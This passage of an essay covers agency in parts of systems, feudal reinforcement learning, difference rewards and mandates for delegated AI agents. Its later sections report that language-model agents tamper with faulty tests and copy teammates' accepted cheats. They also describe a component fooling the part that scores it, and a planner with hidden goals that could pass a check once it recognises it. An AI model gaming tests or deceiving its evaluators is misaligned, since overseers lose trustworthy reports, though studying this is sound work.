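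Bennett and Hacker attack Dennett's milder claim that parts of the brain "sort of" believe and decide things. They ask whether a part that sort of believes something has a reason to act, or only a sort of reason for a sort of action. They argue that explanations that use such vague terms can't explain anything.

The complaint about "sort of" is fair, but we can answer it by naming a definite ability, as the biologist Michael Levin and others who see agency as a matter of degree have tried to do. *Mind Everywhere* (2026), which develops Levin's approach, defines an agent as a system that can promote its goals, and intelligence as the ability to achieve a goal by different means. Groups of cells can have these abilities to some degree without being goal-directed in the way people are.

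Levin (2022) holds that living agents consist of parts that are "themselves agents in important ways". In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, he proposes an *axis of persuadability*, which arranges systems by what it takes to change their behaviour. We have to alter a clock's mechanism, but we can change a thermostat's setting, train a dog, and give a person reasons. The truck's brakes belong near the clock and thermostat, and Imani at the other end.

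*There's Plenty of Room Right Here* (2023) adds that overestimating a system's agency is no worse than underestimating it, because both mistakes make us less effective in dealing with the system. For example, a mechanic who tries to reason with the brakes overestimates their agency, while a manager who treats drivers as machinery underestimates theirs.

*Notes on Compositional Agency* reads Levin's "agency all the way down" as a claim about degrees of agency, not as the literal claim that every agent consists of smaller agents in the full sense, and those of smaller ones still. On this reading, there is no sharp line between agents and other things, and if we could score each system for agency, its parts would score slightly lower than the whole. But scores needn't fall steadily from wholes to parts. A crowd leaving a stadium would score far below any of the spectators, and a chess computer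 far above its transistors. We therefore have to examine a part itself to judge its agency, because we can't infer it from the agency of the whole.

Potter and Mitchell (2022) complain that explanations of behaviour often credit an organism's components with all the causal power and leave out the organism. We can avoid this when studying parts by distinguishing their goals from those of the whole organism. For example, one of Imani's neurons may be competing for energy at the same time as Imani is trying to find a parking space.

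### Four tests for parts

One test is whether the part *adapts to changed consequences*, as Mr Jones did when he got a new lawn. Imani passes this test by driving to the new address if the customer moves house. The brake controller fails it, because it would still ease the pressure if a mechanic altered the brakes so that easing it made the wheels lock.

Another test uses *predictive gain*. Suppose we know all about a part's surroundings and want a short, accurate description of the part. The part has agency to the extent that the best such description refers to its effects on the wider world, not just to its immediate inputs and outputs.

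For example, suppose there are 20 streets between the depot and a customer, and any of them may be closed. That makes 2²⁰, or just over a million, combinations of open and closed streets. A list of the turns Imani would take would need an entry for each combination, but "she tries to reach the customer quickly" predicts most of them. For the brakes, "they ease the pressure when a wheel is about to lock" is already short and accurate, so adding that they are trying to keep the truck on the road doesn't help.

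Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, make the related point that explanations of cells, tissues and organisms that mention goals can be briefer than step-by-step ones and need less computation. This also explains why very simple parts can't score highly, since mentioning a goal can hardly shorten a complete mechanical description that is only one line long.

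A part's score on this test may depend on where it is. A chess program connected to a game steers the game towards a win, but the same program has almost no effect on the world if we disconnect it. The test therefore measures the agency a part has in its place, rather than a property it would keep if we removed it.

A much stricter test is *situational awareness*. *Notes on Compositional Agency* reports that Ngo suggested, in a personal communication, that a part counts as a subagent only if it responds strategically to its place in the wider world in order to advance its purposes. Imani easily passes because she knows that the dispatcher can see where her truck is and that she might lose a shift if a customer complains, and she takes both into account. The brakes and the immune cell fail this test. An ordinary chess program also fails, because it may find brilliant moves but has no information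 about the tournament it is playing in.

The test identifies an important group of parts, since those that understand their position can bargain, mislead their superiors or refuse to cooperate. But it seems too strict as a general definition of a subagent. It doesn't seem to fit the smallest subagents in Ngo's own theory of coalitions, whose tasks can be as narrow as picking up a cup within the next second.

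The last test is *freedom from close management*. A part is *managed* to the extent that something above it restricts its choices, monitors it, and can stop it or change its goal. Suppose the dispatcher sends Imani to collect a parcel from the east depot, then discovers that the parcel is at the west depot. If she is managed, she turns round when the dispatcher calls, but if she were completely unmanaged, she might go to the east depot anyway.

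The example shows why a whole might want to manage its parts. But rules that prevent a few bad choices usually prevent some good ones too. The dispatcher could instead pick drivers who care about getting parcels to customers, and leave them alone. Such a driver would turn round on hearing the news, without an order.

A part's freedom from management depends more on its position than on the part itself. If Imani has four stops, she can visit them in 24 orders, which gives her log₂ 24, or about 4.58 bits of choice. If the dispatcher fixes the order, she has 0 bits, although nothing about her has changed. Freedom from management also isn't enough for agency. Nobody supervises a truck's brakes while it is moving or manages a hurricane, but neither the brakes nor the hurricane has agency.

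It is more useful to ask how much management a part needs than how much it gets. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* (2025) describes Levin's axis in these terms. A system has little agency if we have to control it in detail, and a lot if a high-level instruction is enough. A good driver with an interfering boss needs very little management, despite getting plenty. This does not measure independence, however, because a part that needs only a brief instruction may be unable to refuse one.

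### The dispatcher, the driver and the brakes

The table applies these tests and the section's earlier requirements to three units of the delivery company, assuming that the dispatcher is a person and the brakes follow a fixed rule.

| Test | Dispatcher | Driver | Brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has goals that began with it and nothing else | No | No | No |
| Sets goals and can change them | Yes | Yes | No |
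| Acts as a whole organism | Yes | Yes | No |
| Controls itself from inside | Largely | Largely, but less when following instructions | Slightly |
| Responds to reasons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adapts to changed consequences | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is easier to predict from its distant effects | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Has situational awareness | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is free from close management | Depends on the company | Depends on the dispatcher | Yes, while the truck is moving |

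The verdicts on the two people are stable. Both people fail only the first test, which nobody could pass, and their freedom from management varies with the job. The verdict on the brakes is nearly as stable. The brakes do well only on freedom from management, and they have only the slight internal control that even a hurricane has.

A weaker version of the sceptical argument still holds. If a part can't change its goal or find new ways to achieve it when the old ones stop working, we have little reason to call it an agent. This excludes the brakes but not Imani, regardless of who gave them their goals.

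Parts that have one of these abilities without the other are harder to classify. Suppose the company replaces the dispatcher with routing software that finds the cheapest way to deliver each day's parcels but can't decide to do anything else. It fails Burge's test because it isn't an organism, and it fails Ngo's if it knows nothing about the company or its own place in it. But we can predict its routes much more easily by supposing that it is trying to save money than by following its calculations. If it learns from each month's deliveries and revises its methods when they stop saving money, it also adapts when the consequences of its actions change. It is reasonable to treat the software as an agent when predicting whether it will find a way round a closed bridge, and as a tool when considering whether it might go on strike.

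The immune cell passes a different set of tests. "It is chasing the bacterium" describes its path well and briefly, and Levin would count it as an agent to some degree. But if catching bacteria began to harm the body, the cell would probably go on chasing them until evolution produced a different kind of cell. It would then fail the causal test for the same reason as a thermostat, whose rule changes only when its designers change it.

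## Assigning goals to the components of an artificial agent

Unlike a new employee, who already has goals, a program that learns by trial and reward has none until somebody chooses its reward. When a designer builds an agent out of several such programs, the simplest choice is to reward all of them for the agent's success. Each program then has to estimate how much it contributed, which gets harder as the number of programs grows. The designer can instead give each part a smaller goal, or build some parts without goals.

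### Feudal reinforcement learning

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) models a learning system on a feudal estate. Each manager sets tasks for a sub-manager, rewards or punishes it, and must satisfy its own manager, and only the lowest level acts on the world.

The system follows two rules. Under *reward hiding*, a manager rewards a sub-manager for carrying out its command, whether or not the result helps the manager. Under *information hiding*, a manager receives only as much detail about the world as it needs to choose commands, and a sub-manager has no access to the commands its manager is following.

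Suppose a dispatcher sends a driver to the east depot for a parcel that is at the west depot. Under reward hiding, the driver earns the reward by going east, even though the parcel isn't there. A driver who ignored the order and fetched the parcel from the west depot would earn nothing.

This seemingly perverse arrangement lets the lower levels learn before the whole system has ever succeeded. The driver can get good at reaching the east depot long before the dispatcher learns which depot to choose, and that skill is still useful if the overall task changes.

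Dayan and Hinton tested the idea on a maze of 32 by 32 squares with a hidden goal. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into smaller quarters, and so on, with a manager for each area. A manager could order a move north, south, east or west, or a search of the current area. At first the feudal system did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning because it wasted many moves on orders that the lower levels couldn't carry out, but later it learned much faster. When Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, the system was slow to stop searching the old location, but then explored efficiently because it had already learned to move around the maze. They made little effort to tune the learning settings, so the size of the advantage means little.

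The hierarchy also has drawbacks. Each sub-manager must learn to carry out every command its manager might give, including useless ones, though this also gives the manager influence, as in the earlier calculation with four subgoals. The boundaries between areas sometimes made the agent take a longer route than necessary. A sub-manager that knew its manager's orders could sometimes take a short cut, but if every sub-manager knew everything, each would face a problem as large as the whole maze.

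Reward hiding also makes the result depend heavily on the command. If a dispatcher rewards drivers for the number of doorbells they ring per hour, a driver who learns well will ring and leave before anyone can answer. More practice makes this worse, because the driver's reward doesn't depend on whether customers get their parcels. Only the dispatcher, whose reward falls when deliveries fail, has a reason to change the command.

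Even then, the dispatcher may not realise that the command is at fault. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that after a failure, the system has to find out whether the manager chose a poor goal or the worker failed to achieve a good one. Suppose drivers bring back the right parcel 45 per cent of the time. They may reach the depot on 90 per cent of trips and find the parcel there on half of those, or reach it on half of trips and find the parcel there on 90 per cent of those. In the first case, the dispatcher should choose depots more carefully, and in the second, the drivers need practice. To tell the cases apart, the dispatcher must record whether each driver reached the depot, as well as whether the parcel came back.

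### Two levels that learn at once

Learning is even harder for a manager whose workers are also learning. If a new driver reaches the north depot on only one trip in ten, the dispatcher has good reason to stop sending anyone there. The driver then gets no practice, and the dispatcher never discovers that the north depot would have been the best choice for a competent driver. *S3* (2026) also describes the worker's problem, which is that its task keeps changing while the manager is still changing which subgoals it assigns.

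Dayan and Hinton's managers learned only from attempts in which every level below had obeyed, so the lower levels learned first and the higher levels later. Some recent systems use *hindsight experience replay*, which treats a failed attempt as if its actual result had been the goal. *S3* argues that this makes the worker look stable to the manager but doesn't fix the underlying problem.

Manenti and Iannelli (2025), in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two levels can learn together if the worker learns faster. In their system, the manager picks a goal every *T* steps and the worker picks an action at every step. Both use Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each choice in each situation. If α(*n*) is the size of the worker's *n*th update and β(*n*) the size of the manager's, the main condition is

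β(*n*) / α(*n*) → 0 as *n* grows

The manager then barely changes while the worker learns, so the worker can learn the best response to the manager's current commands. As the manager learns, the worker is therefore always performing nearly as well as it can. If both levels keep trying every option, and some other conditions hold, their estimates settle on values at which each level does the best it can given what the other does.

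In a test on a small grid, the two levels together eventually earned as much reward as ordinary Q-learning. A manager that learned faster sped up training, but one that learned too fast could miss the best policy. The worker also learned faster when it received some of the reward for the overall task, which suggests that strict reward hiding isn't always best. The proof covers only systems with a finite number of situations and a separate estimate for each choice, so it doesn't apply directly to large neural networks.

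FeUdal Networks, a 2017 system described in *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), brought feudal methods to neural networks. Its manager sets the direction in which the agent's state should change, and the worker learns how to produce that change. In today's teams of language models, the manager is often an *orchestrator*, a model that divides up a task and delegates the pieces. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys ways to train such teams. The clearest public example up to May 2026 was Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot reported that its orchestrator could direct up to 100 other agents. Its successor, K2.6, raised the number to 300.

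Developers can keep the manager's problem from changing by no longer training the workers. Puppeteer, a system in Zhang's survey, trains an orchestrator while the agents below it stay fixed. In *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), developers can even add or remove workers without retraining the planner. The planner divides the task into subtasks, then decides for each one whether to use a single worker, combine several answers, or have workers debate or review each other's work. It can try different forms of cooperation on the same subtasks, which makes it easier to distinguish bad results caused by the cooperation from those caused by how it divided the task.

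### Rewarding a component for the difference it makes

Even if every level learns perfectly, a component can earn a high reward without helping the whole. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, investigated which rewards prevent this. An example with roads shows that it isn't enough for the components' rewards to add up to the total for the whole.

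Two routes connect a pair of towns, and each consists of a narrow road and a wide road. If *x* drivers use a road, the cost to each of them is 10*x* on a narrow road and 50 + *x* on a wide one. When six drivers split evenly between the routes, each has a total cost of 30 + 53 = 83. A new link, with a cost of 10 + *x* per driver, then joins the two narrow roads to create a short cut. If all the drivers minimise their own costs, two take each old route and two take the short cut, and everyone's cost rises to 92. Adding a road can therefore make every journey worse, which is known as *Braess' paradox*.

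The drivers' individual costs add up to the total cost, yet no driver has a reason to do what would reduce the total. A driver who left the short cut for an old route would raise their own cost from 92 to 93, but would lower the combined cost of the other five drivers by 29.

Wolpert and Tumer's solution is to reward each component for the difference it makes to the whole:

*D*ᵢ = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z* without *i*)

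Here *z* is what all the components do, *G* measures how well the whole does, and *D*ᵢ is the reward of component *i*. Wolpert and Tumer call this reward the *wonderful life utility*, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never existed.

The last term doesn't depend on what *i* does, because *i* is absent from it. So if *i* changes its behaviour and the others don't, *D*ᵢ and *G* change by the same amount. A driver who left the short cut would gain 28 under this reward, which is how much the total cost would fall.

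Now suppose a company has three self-driving vans and three zones, and *G* is the number of zones with at least one van.

| Zones of vans A, B and C | *G* | *D* for A | *D* for B | *D* for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 and 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, vans A and B are both in zone 1. If either one were removed, the company would still serve two zones, so each gets 0. Without C, it would serve only one, so C gets 1. If A moves to zone 3, its reward and *G* both rise by 1. B's reward also rises, although B hasn't moved, because B is now the only van in zone 1.

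Giving every van the reward *G* would also create the right incentives, but *G* is harder to learn from. The bottom row shows what happens if A moves to zone 3 at the same time as C moves to zone 1. *G* is still 2, so a van rewarded with *G* would learn that moving to zone 3 made no difference. With the difference reward, A can learn that its move helped and C that its move hurt. With thousands of components, the effect of one on *G* would be almost undetectable among the effects of the others.

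The guarantee holds for any reward equal to *G* minus something component *i* can't affect. For example, *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* proposes comparing a component's action with its average action. With B in zone 1 and C in zone 2, the average of *G* over A's three possible zones is 2⅓. A would get −⅓ for staying in zone 1 and ⅔ for moving to zone 3, so moving again gains it 1.

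Sharing credit in a way that looks fairer can lose the guarantee. Zhang's survey includes a method that credits language models with their *Shapley values*, which average the difference a member makes when it joins the team, over every order in which the team could have assembled. In the top row, A and B would each get ½ for zone 1. But if zone 1 counted for three and the other zones for one each, A would get 1½ for staying in zone 1, which B already covers, and only 1 for moving to zone 3, although moving would raise *G*.

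Difference rewards don't solve coordination problems, because the guarantee covers only changes that one component makes on its own. Suppose there are only two vans, one in zone 1 and one in zone 2, and zone 3 is worth three ordinary zones but needs both vans. If either van moves there alone, *G* falls from 2 to 1, so each gets a higher reward for staying, even though *G* would be 3 if both moved.

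The designer must also know what *G* would have been without the component, which can be difficult when one decision affects many later ones. Wolpert and Tumer had to estimate this roughly in their simulations of data networks. Their method still did better than letting each router choose the lowest-cost path for its own traffic, which led to costs up to 32 per cent higher.

Feudal systems can have a similar guarantee. In *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a worker's reward measures how much better its sub-manager did than the sub-manager had predicted. By maximising this reward, each worker also maximises the objective of the whole system. However, the worker's reward no longer depends only on obedience, and the three-level version works only for cooperative problems.

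### Parts that work against the whole

A good reward for a part is not enough if the part learns to pursue something else or can interfere with how the system measures success. *Subsystem Alignment* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), part of the *Embedded Agency* series, discusses how to keep an agent's parts from working against each other.

Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent with one part that forms beliefs and another that acts, using those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the acting part becomes much more capable, it may find it easier to fool the belief-forming part than to improve the world. In the delivery company, a routing program that gets its score from a tracking program might learn to make the tracker record parcels as delivered while they are still in the van. Demski and Garrabrant therefore recommend designs that don't rely on the parts being equally capable.

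They give three reasons why an agent might have such parts. Large tasks need *subgoals*. If a house-building agent creates a part whose only goal is to build stairs, that part may sacrifice the rest of the house for them. The agent therefore also needs *pointers* from each subgoal back to the main goal, so that the part aims for stairs that belong in a good house. But the pointer can't contain the whole goal, because the part would then be a second house-building agent inside the first.

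The remaining reason is that designers often train a program by *searching* through a huge number of possible programs for one that scores well, and the program they find may itself pursue a goal. That goal only has to produce high scores during training. Evolution, for example, favoured creatures that reproduced, but people want many other things and sometimes use contraception.

In a comment on *Subsystem Alignment*, Rohin Shah objects that subgoals needn't be pursued so single-mindedly. When he is writing a post, he doesn't recheck every word to make the post as good as possible. He suggests that the goal of writing it may come with a time limit, or that he judges unusual strategies by his overall goals. This is a good reply for subgoals that an agent sets itself, and designers could copy it by limiting each part's time and having another part review unusual plans. It helps less with parts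 found by search, because the designers may not know those parts' goals.

### Components with capacities but no goals

Perhaps some parts of an agent don't need goals. An agent must want something, know enough about its situation, make plans and carry them out, but different systems can do these things. A map program plans a route home for someone without wanting to go anywhere, and an executor carries out the wishes of a person who has died.

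A designer who needs a routing program could therefore build either of these:

| | Router with a goal | Router without one |
|---|---|---|
| What it receives | "Keep delivery costs low" | "Which order of these stops is cheapest?" |
| A bridge closes | It looks for a way round | It finds a new route if someone asks |
| It gains access to the cost records | It might change them to show lower costs | It has no reason to change them |
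| What the rest of the system must provide | Limits and a good measure of cost | Questions, information and decisions |

Planning doesn't seem to require having the goal that the plan serves. A homeowner can work out how to break into their own house to make it more secure. Separate parts may also be easier to inspect, since we can check a route without knowing why anyone wants to make the trip. But someone has to ask the right questions and pass on the relevant information. The router in the right-hand column won't report that a customer has moved unless asked about it.

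The main doubt is whether a powerful planner can remain free of goals. Search might favour planners that also have goals of their own, and such a planner could bias its advice. One check is to ask the planner the same question under different conditions, such as when someone will follow its advice and when nobody will. If the advice changes although the best route doesn't, the planner may be trying to influence what happens. A planner with its own goals could still pass if it recognised the check.

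A system can pursue a goal even when none of its parts does. If one program repeatedly queries the router for ways to cut costs and another acts on the answers, the combined system pursues low costs. A router without a goal is a sensible choice when people can state the question in advance. When obstacles are unpredictable and nobody is available to consult, the system needs a part that pursues a goal, and the designer must decide what that part may do.

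### Mandates and limits

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, offers definitions for this decision. A *mandate* is a record of what a system may do on someone's behalf, which that person creates and can revoke. An agent has *delegated agency* if a mandate is in force and is autonomous if none is, regardless of where its goals came from. By this definition, a self-driving car whose owner sets the destination and can override the trip isn't autonomous.

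Having a mandate doesn't make something an agent. Ferreira counts a thermostat's setting as a minimal mandate, because a person sets it and can change it. But the thermostat is only a "delegated system", since an agent must also be able to assess what matters in a situation and revise its behaviour in response to feedback, among other things.

*Authority containment* is the requirement that nobody can delegate more authority than they have. If *i* delegates to *j*, then

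what *j* may do ⊆ what *i* has authorised *j* to do

and when several parties set firm limits, all of them apply. If the company allows deliveries from 8 until 20, the customer accepts them from 10 until 22, and the city bans vans after 18, a driver may deliver between 10 and 18. The overlap can also be empty, as in Bennett's over-constrained systems.

*Agency loss* measures how far an agent falls short of the best it could have done for its principal within those limits:

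agency loss = *V*(best permitted action) − *V*(chosen action)

*V* is the value of an action according to the mandate. Suppose nobody answers the door and, under the mandate, leaving the parcel with a neighbour has a value of 8, trying again tomorrow 6, and leaving it in the rain 3. A program that leaves it in the rain to finish the route sooner has an agency loss of 5. If the program forced open the back door instead, Ferreira would record a violation of authority rather than an agency loss.

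The loss may come from missing information rather than bad intentions or a lack of ability. For example, an evaluator may have information that the program lacked, such as that the neighbour was at home. Ferreira therefore distinguishes such losses from those caused by misunderstood mandates, mistaken limits, poor coordination or learning in the wrong direction. Doing more than the task requires can also be a loss if it creates costs or changes that nobody authorised.

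These definitions are theoretical, and Ferreira reports no experiments. They make clear what to measure, but someone still has to supply the values. Limits on each part also don't necessarily limit what the parts can do together. For example, if one program may read customers' addresses and another may publish text on the company's website, the two can work together to publish an address even though neither could do so by itself.

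### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that AI agents can also behave very differently together than alone. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial language models.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program failed. The agents had instructions not to tamper with tests or write code just to pass a particular one, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made its program pass the faulty test anyway.

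Seven per cent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Vaid then formed teams of 4 or 16 agents. Each team worked for three rounds and shared a record of the programs its members had submitted in the previous round. An automatic label marked a program as accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one, and as rejected otherwise.

In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent of the agents cheated. Teamwork didn't cause this. The team instructions included a sentence saying that programs that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid showed this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 did.

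In later rounds, the record had a large effect.

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest programs by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The figures come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. But rejecting a cheat clearly didn't stop others from copying it. The reviewer in the bottom row caught 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated too. One explanation is that even a rejected cheat shows how to pass a test that no honest program can pass.

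Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Every agent saw its six neighbours' latest programs, without labels. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others. Cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when the planted honest agents said nothing, but reached only 12 per cent when they warned others about the faulty test. In teams, warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent if it was labelled as accepted.

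The evidence that cheating carries over to new tasks is mixed. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. The difference almost vanished when a new agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, and in the large networks no agent cheated on the second problem.

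Claude Opus 5.5 did not copy cheats and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Fourteen of the experiments used only gpt-5.6-luna, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to other kinds of work.

Difference rewards wouldn't have prevented the cheating if *G* had counted accepted programs, because every successful cheat would have increased *G*. Vaid suggests accepting a program only after it passes hidden tests, which would make *G* a better measure.

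The results also show why testing components one at a time isn't enough. A developer who tested gpt-5.6-luna alone on these problems would conclude that it rarely cheats. They could discover most of the problem by giving a single agent a record that contained an accepted cheat. But they would have to run the agents together to find out what records they will produce for one another.
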